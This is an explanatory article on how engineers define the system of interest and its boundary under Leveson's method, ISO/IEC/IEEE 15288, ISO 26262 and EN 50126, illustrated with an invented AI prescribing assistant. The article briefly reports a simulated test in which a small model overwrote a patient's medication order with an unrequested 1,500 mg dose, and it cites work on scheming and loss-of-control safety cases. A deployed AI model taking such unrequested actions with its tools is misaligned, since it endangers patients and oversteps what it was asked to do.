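# How systems and safety engineering define the system of interest and its boundary

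## What a system boundary is and what depends on it

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing, building and running things with many interacting parts, such as aircraft, railways and hospital computer networks. It began after the Second World War, when informal design methods often produced missile and defence systems that missed their goals (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Safety engineering is the part of this work that aims to prevent deaths, injuries and other serious losses. Work in both fields starts by deciding which system is under study and where it ends. The **system boundary** is the line between that system and everything else.

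### Systems and their surroundings

A **system**, as Leveson and Thomas define it, is a set of components that act together as a whole to achieve a common goal. The goal is essential. Few people would call a shoe, a star and a locomotive a system unless somebody could think of a purpose for considering them together. The parts of a system are its **system elements**. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists hardware, software, data, people, procedures and even naturally occurring things among them. An **interface** is a point where elements or whole systems act on or communicate with each other.

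Most systems contain smaller systems and belong to larger ones, so engineers call the one a project is about the **system of interest**. It is usually defined as the system whose life cycle is under consideration, as in *System-of-Interest (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK). The system's **environment** is everything outside its boundary that can affect the system or be affected by it.

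An observer chooses where a system's boundary goes; nothing in the physical world settles it. The systems theorist Peter Checkland called a boundary "a distinction made by an observer", wording that SEBoK's *System Boundary (glossary)* (2025) reproduces. In *Introduction to Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, Adcock, Wells and colleagues likewise leave it to the observer to identify a system, and an Open University course treats choosing what to include as a design decision in its own right.

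Leveson and Thomas use an airport to show that people can look at the same buildings and define different systems without any of them being mistaken. A traveller sees the airport as a way of getting somewhere, an airline sees it as a place to load and unload passengers and cargo, and a shopkeeper sees it as a supply of customers. The airline's system includes check-in counters, ramps and taxiways, while the shopkeeper's includes shops and shoppers.

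### What the boundary fixes

Analysts are free to choose where to draw the system boundary, but their choice largely determines which harms count as hazards, who has to prevent them, what evidence bears on safety, and what everybody merely assumes.

Safety engineers use the word **hazard** more narrowly than ordinary speech does, though their standards differ on the wording. Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines it as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. She writes the relation like this:

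Hazard + Environmental Conditions ⇒ Accident (Loss)

In this sense, the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, not the mountain itself. One term of the formula lies inside the boundary and the other outside, so an analyst who moves the boundary moves conditions from one term to the other.

Her example of an automatic door shows how much the hazards can change. For the door considered alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a building, people may also be unable to get out during a fire, so a sensible designer makes the door open on request. On a train, opening on request between stations is itself a hazard, so the rule that protected people in the building would endanger passengers. The mechanism could be identical in all three places. An engineer could study it on a bench without finding the danger of a fall from a moving train, because that danger arises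 from the train and door together.

The boundary also determines who is responsible for preventing a hazard. Suppose a chemical plant leaks and residents die. The deaths depend on the leak, but also on the wind, where people live and how well the town can evacuate. The plant's designers control only some of these factors. If the boundary encloses only the plant, *Engineering a Safer World* defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release of chemicals, which the designers are responsible for preventing. If the boundary also includes local government, then zoning laws and evacuation plans become safety measures too, and someone within the system has to provide them. Leveson advises drawing the boundary around what designers can control, a rule central to her method of hazard analysis.

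Conditions outside the boundary still affect safety. They enter the safety argument as **scoping assumptions**, which are statements about things outside the boundary that the argument relies on without proving. For example, a plant's designers might assume that few people live nearby. Leveson points out that such conditions change over time. A company builds a plant far from any town, and over the years people move closer for jobs or cheap land. A release that would once have harmed nobody can then kill people, even though the plant itself hasn't changed.

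The boundary also limits what evidence can show. In many industries a developer must present a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, adds that the system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Ten years of records showing that a door always opened on request are good evidence for an office block, but for a train they are, if anything, a reason to worry, because train doors must stay shut while the train is moving.

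### The prescribing assistant

A **general-purpose model** is an AI model that a developer trains for a wide range of tasks rather than one specified function. A hospital, a bank and a games studio can all buy access to the same model. What it can do for each depends partly on what they attach to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists tools, permissions and operating environments among the conditions that shift the frontier of AI capability. The useful unit for a customer is therefore often the **configured system**, meaning the model at a stated version together with its prompts, tools, filters, memory and permissions.

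The **prescribing assistant** is an invented but realistic example of such a purchase. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes existing systems that read a patient's chart, draft orders through software tools and then wait for a clinician to sign them off.

In the invented assistant, a doctor types a request, say to restart a patient's heart drug. A prompt and retrieval layer adds the hospital's standing instructions and looks up the patient's current medicines, allergies and test results. All this goes to a general-purpose model hosted on its provider's servers, which writes a draft order and calls a tool to submit it. A dose-limit checker, which is ordinary software with a table of maximum doses, blocks any draft above the limit for that drug. A pharmacist reads the drafts that pass and approves, corrects or rejects them, and only approved orders go to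 the ward.

The assistant relies on three other things. The patient record system, which the whole hospital uses, supplies the facts and stores the approved orders. The model provider runs the model and answers the hospital's support calls. The provider's training pipeline consists of the data, software and people that shaped the model before the hospital saw it. The provider can also update the model, and the hospital may first notice an update when the drafts read differently.

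### Three boundaries around one assistant

An analyst could draw the system boundary around the model alone, the configured system, or the configured system and its pharmacist, and each choice supports a different safety claim.

| Boundary | Inside | Assumed about the outside | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model at a stated version | Someone supplies correct facts about the patient and checks the draft | Given a correct and complete account of the patient, the model seldom drafts a harmful order |
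| Configured system | The model, the prompt and retrieval layer, the submission tool, the dose-limit checker and their permissions | The record system is accurate; a pharmacist reviews every draft; the provider does not change the model unannounced | Drafts that reach the pharmacist fit the patient's current record and stay within dose limits |
| Configured system with pharmacist | All of the above, the pharmacist and the approval procedure | The record system is accurate; the hospital keeps enough trained pharmacists on duty; the provider does not change the model unannounced | Harmful orders seldom reach the ward |

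Suppose the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. Her record includes a new blood test, but the retrieval layer fetches last month's. The model drafts the usual dose of digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The dose is under the checker's maximum, and a busy pharmacist approves it.

If the boundary encloses only the model, nothing hazardous has happened, because the model gave a sound answer to the facts it received and the mistake lies in its environment. If the boundary encloses the configured system, the same event is a hazard that the hospital's software team has to prevent. The team then needs evidence of how reliably the retrieval layer finds the latest test result, which it can't get from the model's score on a medical exam. The pharmacist's approval counts as a system failure only if the boundary also includes the pharmacist. Safety engineering then also has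 to cover the number of orders per shift and the layout of the approval screen.

Some hazards exist only when the system boundary is wide enough to include a model's tools. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, includes a simulated test in which a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was asked to update a patient's medication, but the request did not give the new dose. The model first tried to submit an update without reading any document or saying which one to change. On its second attempt, it overwrote an existing order with 1,500 milligrams of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. Without a tool, the model could have written a bad sentence but could not have changed the order.

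Measured performance also depends on where the boundary is drawn. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model on 213 prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, in arrangements close to the three in the table. The model alone contradicted the drug's label or established clinical guidance on 19.7% of the prescriptions. When software inserted the relevant label text into the prompt, the figure fell to 4.7%. With this addition, the model flagged all 62 prescriptions that experts had judged inappropriate, along with 15 of the 151 sound ones. Pharmacists working with the flags dismissed ten of the false alarms, and accuracy rose from 93% to 97.2%. They also dismissed one correct warning, so on this sample the software alone missed no inappropriate prescriptions, but the software and pharmacists together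 missed one.

In the table, an analyst who draws the boundary around the configured system relies on the pharmacist to catch bad prescriptions that the software lets through. But in the same experiment, two pharmacists working without the tool found only 34 of the 62 bad prescriptions. Both had one or two years' experience, so senior staff might well do better. The tool also reviewed prescriptions that doctors had already written and drafted none itself, and the sample contained no clinically significant drug interactions. The figures therefore offer a comparison with the prescribing assistant but don't predict how it would perform.

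Combining a person with a model does not improve every kind of decision either. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave pharmacists constructed hospital cases with 91 error scenarios. The pharmacists' accuracy was 61% with a model's help and 46% without it, although the differences between pharmacist, model and the two together were not statistically significant. On inappropriate dosing, the kind of error that matters most for the prescribing assistant, their accuracy fell from 52% to 43% with the model's help. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably score differently.

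With lay users the gap can be much larger. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested models of the GPT-4o era on ten medical scenarios, first alone and then with members of the public using them, in a trial with 1,298 participants. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in roughly a third, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. These models are also old, and patients at home lack a pharmacist's training. But a high score for a model alone is evidence for the first claim in the table, and supporting the third takes further argument.

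All three claims could fail if the provider changes the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) work through a similar problem for a fictional robotics company that buys an AI coding agent. They want a safety case to state what is inside the assured boundary, what is part of the environment and what is out of scope. The company assures "the configured instance, and not the model", and treats the supplied model as part of the environment. If the supplier moves to a new version, the agent loses permission to merge code until the company has revalidated it. Barrett and colleagues also observe that a customer gets the AI without the oversight it had at the developer. By that reasoning, a provider's claim that its model is safe when its own staff oversee it would not carry over to a hospital pharmacy.

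*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which studies how a company might lose control of AI it uses internally, puts the boundary much further out, around the developer's entire organisation, including managers and engineers as well as the model. A safety case can also leave the boundary unclear. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Google DeepMind's published case did not indicate whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. For buyers in the hospital's position, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds only limited guidance on drawing boundaries for systems that combine parts from several vendors.

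## System of interest, enabling systems and environment in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 provides widely used terms for what belongs to a system and what doesn't, which a hospital needs when it buys parts from several vendors. Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the standard jointly with the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, and the current edition dates from May 2023. It describes the work done on a system from its conception to its retirement. It is not specifically a safety standard, but clause 3.40 defines safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". A project has to state those conditions, and it needs a system boundary to do so.

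The prescribing assistant consists mainly of software, and for such systems ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 refers engineers to a related standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. The two share a process model and differ mostly in their explanatory notes, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

### The vocabulary

The standard defines both system of interest (3.48) and system element (3.47). Elements can also be services, facilities or materials, so an element need not be something the system's owner can touch or install. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a security guide from the US standards institute NIST, adds whole organisations to the list.

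Clause 3.16 defines the **environment** as the "context determining the setting and circumstances of all influences upon a system". A note on stakeholders' concerns (3.10) includes legal, economic and social influences, so the assistant's environment includes a new prescribing law as well as the ward's wireless network. Read literally, the definition covers only influences on the system. However, the definition of safety lists the environment, in this sense, among the things a system might endanger, so an analyst also has to consider the system's effects on its environment.

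The standard's definition of an interface (3.19) covers the points where elements meet. Systems also have interfaces with their surroundings, and NIST calls anything outside the system of interest that exchanges data, energy or other resources with it an "interfacing system". Enabling systems and interoperating systems are both interfacing systems.

An **enabling system** (3.15) supports the system of interest during its life cycle but "does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation". Typical examples are factories, software development environments and maintenance systems. An **interoperating system** (3.20) exchanges information with the system of interest and uses the information it receives. NIST adds that the two interact to perform a function together.

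PPI's *Application Guidance on ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288:2015*, a training firm's critique of the previous edition, objects that supporting a system is different from enabling it. A power supply supports the equipment it feeds, but engineers can design the two separately once their requirements agree. They can't design a product and its production system separately, because the internal design of each depends on the other. The objection still applies because the 2023 definition also relies on the word "supports".

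### Operators and the operating space

The analyst decides whether people are inside the boundary. Under a note to the definition of operator (3.24), an individual operator, together with that person's knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element of the system. According to another note, a person performs operations *on* a system or *of* it depending on whether the operating instructions lie within the boundary.

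PPI gives the example of a car, where the system of interest could be the car alone or the car with its driver. Companies commonly put the technology and its operating instructions inside the boundary and leave the operator out. They thereby accept responsibility for how the car behaves only when the driver follows the instructions.

A supplier of the prescribing assistant could do the same by including the approval procedure and excluding the pharmacist. The supplier would then be responsible for a harmful order that passed a correct review, but not for one that a pharmacist approved too hastily. This division is fair only if the pharmacist can follow the procedure in practice. If the supplier's procedure takes ten minutes per draft, a pharmacist who receives sixty drafts an hour cannot follow it.

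The standard also defines a **concept of operations** (3.9), a broad statement, in words and diagrams, of an organisation's assumptions or intentions about its operations. According to a note, it provides the basis for bounding the operating space and the system's capabilities, interfaces and operating environment. The similarly named operational concept (3.23) is narrower and describes a particular system from the viewpoint of its users and operators.

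The hospital's concept of operations might limit the assistant to adult wards and to hours when a pharmacist is on duty. A request from the children's ward at three in the morning would then fall outside the operating space, although the software would be the same. A doctor could still type the request, so unless somebody builds a check that refuses it, the restriction is a scoping assumption about how doctors behave.

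### Recursion

Engineers can apply the standard's processes to a system, then to its elements, then to the elements of those elements. The standard calls this **recursion** (3.31), and reserves "iteration" (3.28) for repeating a process at the same level. When the hospital's engineers apply the processes to the assistant's retrieval layer, that layer becomes the system of interest. The model and the dose-limit checker, which are also elements of the assistant, become part of the layer's environment.

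Changing the level is useful in the digoxin example, where the retrieval layer fetched last month's blood test. Engineers working at the level of that layer can require it to return the latest kidney result and test that without involving the model. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-2, a 2024 guide to applying the standard, adds that every element has its own life cycle and enabling systems. For the retrieval layer, one enabling system might be a test rig stocked with invented patient records.

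Engineers can keep dividing a system into smaller elements, but NIST says to stop at "understandable and manageable" elements that they can develop, buy or reuse. Most parts that can be bought are also understandable, since a hospital that buys a server also gets a data sheet describing what the server does. A general-purpose AI model is easy to buy but hard to understand. The hospital cannot break it down further because it has no access to the model's internals. The provider has access, but the model consists of a very large set of numerical weights that don't divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

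### Systems of systems

Some systems are made up of other systems that already have their own owners and purposes. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839, a companion standard from 2019, defines a **system of systems** as a set of systems or elements that together provide a capability none of the member systems could provide alone. In air transport, for example, the members include aircraft, airports and traffic management systems.

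That definition alone would cover almost any complicated machine. The standard therefore relies on a test that the systems engineer Mark Maier proposed in 1998. Maier listed five characteristics, including geographical distribution and emergent behaviour, but treated two as decisive. Members have operational independence, meaning each can do something useful by itself, and managerial independence, meaning different organisations run them, perhaps with different goals. A set of parts that lacks either one is not a system of systems, however complex or scattered it is.

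Managerial independence limits what a project can change in its surroundings. An airport, for example, can't redesign the aircraft that land there. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839 recommends that a project identify the outside systems and services it depends on, and those that depend on it, and assess how far it can influence them. The project should then negotiate these dependencies and monitor them for changes. Not every system of systems has a body responsible for the whole. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 gives the subject more prominence by moving it from an annex to clause 5.4 of the main text. ISO/IEC/IEEE 21839 is now due for revision.

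The hospital's patient record system has operational independence, because staff would use it with or without the assistant. Its managerial independence is less clear, but an IT department with its own budget and priorities may give it enough. The provider's model service has both kinds of independence. The rest of the assistant lacks operational independence, because its dose-limit checker is useless without drafts from the model to check. The assistant without its model is therefore not a member system, though the complete assistant can be one, alongside the record system.

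### Which processes fix the boundary

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-2 advises a project to begin with the system's purpose, its boundaries "(including human interactions)" and its stakeholders, before anyone knows how the system will be built. This work spans five of the standard's technical processes.

In business or mission analysis (6.4.1), the hospital works out what problem it wants to solve, perhaps that doctors spend too long writing routine orders. This provides a bounding framework for stakeholder needs and requirements definition (6.4.2), in which the project team finds out what doctors, pharmacists and others need from the system. Deciding who counts as a stakeholder takes judgement. System requirements definition (6.4.3) turns those needs into requirements on a collection of interacting elements whose structure is still open. Architecture definition (6.4.4) and design definition (6.4.5)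 then settle the structure and how to realise it. Engineers can revise earlier work. Dividing the requirements among elements raises further problems.

The standard does not prescribe the names or formats of the resulting documents, and another companion, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289, covers their contents. In practice, a concept of operations can record the business analysis, and an operational concept and a set of stakeholder requirements can record what users need. The later processes produce system requirements, an architecture description and a design description. No single document need contain the whole boundary, so a reviewer may have to look in the concept of operations for the operating space, the requirements for the outside interfaces and the architecture description for the elements.

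A hospital that already has a contract with a model provider may go through this sequence backwards, choosing the system's most important element, the model, before deciding what the system is for.

### The prescribing assistant in the standard's terms

The table takes the configured system as the system of interest.

| Part | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and retrieval layer, submission tool, dose-limit checker | System elements | They handle each request inside the boundary |
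| General-purpose model | System element, bought as a service | It writes the drafts |
| Patient record system | Interoperating system | It supplies patient facts, and receives and uses approved orders |
| Pharmacist | Operator in the environment | Becomes an element if the analyst widens the boundary |
| Doctor | User in the environment | Types requests but is not part of the software |
| Provider's support desk | Enabling system | It helps keep the assistant running but drafts nothing |
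| Provider's training pipeline | Enabling system | It shaped the model before the hospital used it |
| Patients, wards, prescribing law | Environment | They influence the assistant or feel its effects |

Engineers could reasonably dispute the entries for the model and the training pipeline.

### Is a hosted model an element or an interoperating system?

The model runs on the provider's servers, serves other customers and has a life cycle that the hospital does not manage. The definition of an interoperating system can't be used to decide whether the model is outside the boundary, because it describes systems that are already outside. The model fits the definition in that it receives a prompt and uses it to write a draft, but the retrieval layer and the dose-limit checker also exchange and use information, and nobody would put them outside for that reason.

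Purpose is a better guide to a system's boundary than dependence or ownership. SEBoK's *System (glossary)* reproduces the 2015 edition's definition of a system as interacting elements "organized to achieve one or more stated purposes". The assistant's purpose is to draft medication orders, and the model is an element because it determines what the drafts contain. The assistant's dependence on the model is weak evidence, since the assistant also depends on electricity, which doesn't determine what the drafts contain. Services can be elements, so the model can be one even though the provider owns the servers.

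The hospital could reasonably place the model in the environment instead, since it can't inspect or repair the model and Leveson advises analysts to draw the boundary around what designers can control. Barrett and colleagues' fictional robotics company accordingly places its supplied model in the environment. A wrong dose in a draft would then be an outside condition for the software team to guard against, much like a wrong entry in the patient record. This might make the team more suspicious of the model.

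In the prescribing assistant, though, the model seems better classified as an element. The hospital wants to make a claim about the drafts, and it will struggle to support that claim if it treats the model that writes them as part of the environment. This classification also gives the hospital a duty to baseline the model, which may be hard to meet. Under the standard, a baseline (3.8) is a formally approved version of an item, fixed at a specific time. The hospital can baseline the dose-limit checker by keeping a copy, but it can baseline the model only if the provider agrees to keep that version available and unchanged. Without such an agreement, the hospital would have to manage the model like a member of a system of systems, by negotiating with the provider and watching for changes.

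### Is a training pipeline only an enabling system?

Under the wording of clause 3.15, the pipeline is an enabling system because it supports the model's production and no part of it needs to run when a doctor types a request. It influences the model's behaviour but is still an enabling system, just as a foundry determines how strong a steel beam is without becoming part of the bridge.

But a bridge engineer can specify the beam's strength and test the beam against that specification, whereas nobody can write a comparable specification for a model's answer to every possible prescribing request. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the standard for AI system life cycles numbered 5338, a machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of being programmed with it, and formal tests of its correctness have inherent limitations. Some of the evidence about the finished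 model is therefore in the pipeline. If the training data contained very few patients with failing kidneys, the provider could discover this by examining the data, while a hospital testing the finished model might not try such cases.

PPI's point about factories applies here because the designs of a product and its production system depend on each other, and the hospital takes part in neither. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-2 distinguishes a project's *span of interest*, which includes its system of interest and all related enabling systems, from its *span of control*, which includes the system of interest and only those enabling systems that the project directly controls. The pipeline is within the hospital's span of interest but outside its span of control. The provider controls the pipeline and can treat it as a system of interest in its own right, as a note to clause 3.15 allows.

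The hospital also relies on judgements that the provider made with other uses in mind. NIST warns that reusing a system in a new environment may violate the assumptions under which it was judged trustworthy. A provider that tested its model mainly on office work and programming may have had good reasons for its conclusions, but those reasons don't apply to using the model for work involving digoxin.

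The pipeline can also continue to affect the assistant after the hospital starts using it, because the provider may train a new version and replace the old one with it. The safety analysis should therefore include the pipeline, even though it is correctly classed as an enabling system. The hospital can ask the provider for information about the training data and test each new version before use. If the hospital trained the model further on its own past orders, it would control that part of the pipeline and would have to check those orders for errors.

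### AI life cycles in ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 5338, first published in December 2023 (ISO, 2023), adapts the 15288 scheme to machine learning and to systems built on hand-coded knowledge. Later guidance on 15288 itself includes the 2024 editions of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-1 and 24748-2. The second of these adds an example of interfacing, enabling and interoperating systems, and material on DevOps, in which the same teams develop, release and operate software.

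ISO/IEC 5338 keeps all fourteen technical processes from 15288, some with changes, and adds three: knowledge acquisition (6.4.7), AI data engineering (6.4.8) and continuous validation (6.4.14). Conventional parts of a system, such as the dose-limit checker, can still follow 15288 or 12207.

Clause 6.2.6.3 of ISO/IEC 5338 gives datasets and data preparation scripts as examples of elements of an AI system, which organisations should manage "just like any other system element". The clause is about preserving knowledge for reuse, so it probably isn't meant to define the system boundary, although read literally it places part of the training pipeline inside the system. The standard also extends the acquisition process to cover data, but acknowledges that contracts and acceptance criteria for datasets are very difficult to formalise.

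The standard allows for the possibility that separate organisations may own the data, the model and the remaining code, as in the hospital's case. Its sequence for developing a model fits the hospital less well. In that sequence, developers set requirements for the model, acquire and prepare data, train, test, deploy, and test again after deployment. The provider of a general-purpose model has usually finished training it before the hospital writes any requirements, so those requirements can help the hospital choose a model but don't influence how it is trained. The hospital joins at the first round of testing, when it can accept the model, reject it or build safeguards around it.

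Continuous validation suits the hospital better. ISO/IEC 5338 applies it even to models that don't learn while in use, because the world around them can change. In **data drift**, the inputs change, as when the hospital opens a dialysis unit and many requests now concern patients unlike those in the original tests. In **concept drift**, the desired output changes, as when a new guideline lowers the recommended dose of a drug and a draft that was right last year is now wrong. If the hospital also reruns a fixed set of test requests at intervals, it may notice a model update that the provider never announced.

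## Item definition in ISO 26262 and system definition in EN 50126

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 lets a project define its system's boundary across several documents. Safety standards for cars and railways are stricter and require engineers to describe the system and its surroundings before they analyse its hazards. Carmakers write an item definition under ISO 26262, and railway engineers write a system definition under EN 50126.

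### What an item definition contains

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for **functional safety**, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase, before engineers settle the detailed design. In this phase, they write the item definition (clause 5), analyze hazards (clause 6), and develop a functional safety concept (clause 7) that outlines how the vehicle will detect and handle faults.

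In ISO 26262, an **item** is a system or combination of systems that implements a function at the vehicle level. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), the item also defines where engineers apply the standard. Power steering can be an item because it changes how the car moves, but a microcontroller inside the steering unit can only be an element of an item.

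Under clause 5.4.1, engineers describe what the item does by recording its functions and operating modes, the legal requirements on it, the performance the vehicle needs from it, and any failure modes and hazards already known, usually from earlier products. Under clause 5.4.2, they define the item's boundary by listing its elements and interfaces, its effects on the rest of the vehicle, what it and other items need from each other, and the situations in which it will operate. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International advises that, by the end of this work, the item should seem like an existing design to its key designers and managers.

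*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, a study by Becker, Brewer and colleagues for the US road safety agency, applied the concept phase to two kinds of steering. In electric power steering, a motor adds to the driver's steering effort, and a steering column connects the steering wheel to the road wheels. Full steer-by-wire has no column, and the driver's movements reach the road wheels only as electronic signals. The study identified four potential vehicle-level hazards for electric power steering and six for steer-by-wire.

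Becker and colleagues listed complete loss of steering for steer-by-wire but not for power steering. A steering column can also break, but they left that failure out of the power steering analysis because ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems. Someone else has to address the column under other rules, and the item definition should make that clear.

### From the item definition to a hazard rating

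Engineers start the analysis by working out how each function in the item definition could go wrong, for instance by acting too strongly, too late or in the wrong direction. One function of the power steering is to detect how hard the driver is turning the wheel. If the sensor measures that force as acting in the opposite direction, the motor may push the wrong way and the car may move sideways when nobody intended it to.

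Engineers then combine the malfunction with the operating modes and situations in which it would matter, such as driving at speed beside oncoming traffic. They rate each resulting hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability. The standard's classes are roughly these:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
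| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of operating time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% of operating time | Under 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of operating time | – |

The three classes determine an **automotive safety integrity level** (ASIL), which ISO (2018) defines as one of four levels, from A to the most stringent, D. The level determines which of the standard's requirements engineers must meet. The standard assigns levels with a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Any lower total is labelled QM (quality management) and requires no special safety measures under ISO 26262.

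JTEKT, a steering manufacturer, puts a malfunction of electric power steering in the highest class for severity, exposure and controllability because it can make the car behave in ways the driver did not intend. The class numbers add up to 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the steering is ASIL D. If nine drivers in ten could keep control, the controllability class would be C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C. Engineers write a safety goal for each hazardous event that receives an ASIL. Here the goal might be that the steering must not turn the car without a valid command. All later safety requirements derive from these goals.

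Controllability makes the rating depend on the driver, whom most item definitions leave outside the item. For cars that steer and brake themselves while a human supervises, Becker and colleagues therefore distinguish between an attentive driver, who can take over at once, and an inattentive one, who cannot. Studies have repeatedly found that people are bad at monitoring a machine that requires no action from them. The same electronic fault may deserve a higher ASIL when the driver is inattentive.

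The position of the boundary can also change the rating. Under clause 6.4.1, engineers rate the item as though it had no safety mechanisms of its own, because the rating determines how good those mechanisms must be. But they may count a safety measure outside the item if it is available and sufficiently independent. A company could therefore lower an ASIL without changing the car, by redrawing the item so that a protective device falls outside it. The independence requirement is the main safeguard against this, and a reviewer should check it whenever a safety device is just outside the boundary.

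When engineers look for hazards in their own system, they also presume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly, as *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020) points out. This keeps the analysis manageable, because the other systems should each get their own. However, a bad item definition can then hide a problem. If two teams each believe a shared sensor belongs to the other's item, both will presume it works.

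### System definition and operational context in EN 50126

The railway standard *EN 50126-1* (2017, amended in 2024) is wider in scope than ISO 26262. It covers reliability, availability and maintainability as well as safety, and applies to anything from a signal to a train. It divides a system's life into twelve phases. The second, system definition and operational context, comes after the concept phase and before risk analysis. The international counterpart, IEC 62278-1, keeps this phase under the same name and adds an annex of guidance on defining the system.

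In the second phase, engineers set the system's boundary and interfaces and describe how the railway will use it. Railway News' *EN 50126 Project Compliance Checklist* (2023) includes operating hours per year, environmental conditions, mission profiles and expected service life in that description. Railway engineers can often give actual figures because they know the line, the timetable and the steepest gradient, whereas a carmaker has to guess where its customers will drive.

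The system definition for a level crossing might put the warning lights, barriers, controller and train detector inside the boundary, and the trains, road traffic and line speed limit outside it. Suppose the detector is 1,000 metres from the road and the equipment needs 30 seconds to warn drivers and clear the crossing. At the speed limit of 100 km/h, a train takes 36 seconds to arrive. If the railway later raises the limit to 160 km/h, the train arrives in 22.5 seconds and can hit a car even though every component of the crossing works as designed. The system definition should therefore record the speed limit in the operational context, so that anyone proposing to raise it has a chance of finding it there.

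Risk analysis then uses the same description. The hazard "road open when a train arrives" has catastrophic severity because a train may hit a full bus. Accident frequency depends on how often the equipment fails and how many trains and vehicles use the crossing. The traffic figures come from the operational context. A crossing on a farm track with five trains a day and one on a main road with two hundred trains a day can have identical equipment but very different risks. EN 50126 has no controllability class like the one in ISO 26262, so a motorist's chance of braking in time becomes part of the frequency estimate. Each railway sets its own scale for what risk is tolerable.

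In EN 50126's second part, whether an event counts as a hazard depends on where the system boundary is drawn. If a level crossing's train detector misses a train, that is a hazard when the system is the detector, but a cause of a hazard when the system is the whole crossing. The railway can therefore set a maximum rate for missed trains at the detector's boundary and leave the supplier to investigate what inside the detector might cause them.

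### Parts that suppliers build before they know the use

Many suppliers, such as chip makers, develop a part before any customer has written an item definition for a system that will use it. ISO 26262 therefore allows a **safety element out of context**, which ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, describes as an element developed for an assumed context rather than a particular one.

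According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier makes justified assumptions about the missing safety goals, system architecture and operating conditions, derives safety requirements from them, and designs and tests the part against those requirements. It then gives customers its **assumptions of use**, the conditions it expects the final system to meet. These cover matters such as the ASIL, timing and diagnostics. For example, the maker of a steering sensor might assume ASIL D and assume that the steering controller will detect within 20 milliseconds if the sensor stops sending.

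The carmaker, or whoever integrates the part, must check each assumption against the real item. If the controller's detection time of 50 milliseconds doesn't match the assumption, someone has to change the controller, change the sensor or show that the difference doesn't matter. The procedure works only if this check is done. The standard gives little practical detail on the procedure, and *Systematic application of ISO 26262 on a SEooC*, a paper with contributors from the carmaker Stellantis and the University of York, criticises it for lacking a systematic process.

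Railways handle the same problem with a chain of safety cases. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, distinguishes three kinds:

- A **generic product** safety case covers a product that can serve in many applications.
- A **generic application** safety case covers a class of applications, such as a standard signalling design for rural lines.
- A **specific application** safety case covers one installation, including its design and how the contractor actually built it.

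Each case can rely on the ones before it, provided it deals with their **safety-related application conditions**, which users of a product or design must follow for its safety case to hold. An axle counter, for instance, shows whether a stretch of track is empty by counting the wheels that enter and leave. Its generic product case might set two conditions: trains must not exceed a certain speed, and staff must confirm that the track is empty before they reset the count to zero. The designers of a rural signalling system can meet the speed condition by restricting their design to slower lines. They can't control what staff do, so they pass the reset condition on. The specific application case for one line must then show that the line's rulebook contains the check and that staff have learned it.

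The two industries' documents look alike, but an automotive supplier begins with assumptions and designs the part to suit them, whereas a railway application condition is closer to an instruction. It comes with a finished argument, and a later safety case has to address it. The last safety case in the railway chain is the specific application case. If nobody has dealt with the reset condition by the time the line opens, that case has a visible gap, and an assessor can refuse to accept it. British defence contracts also use a related record of assumptions.

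### Performance limits and AI components

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe if it works as intended. A camera system that meets its specification but mistakes a road sign for a car has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense. ISO 21448 addresses this problem under the name **safety of the intended functionality** (SOTIF). ISO (2022) published its first edition to replace a 2019 specification.

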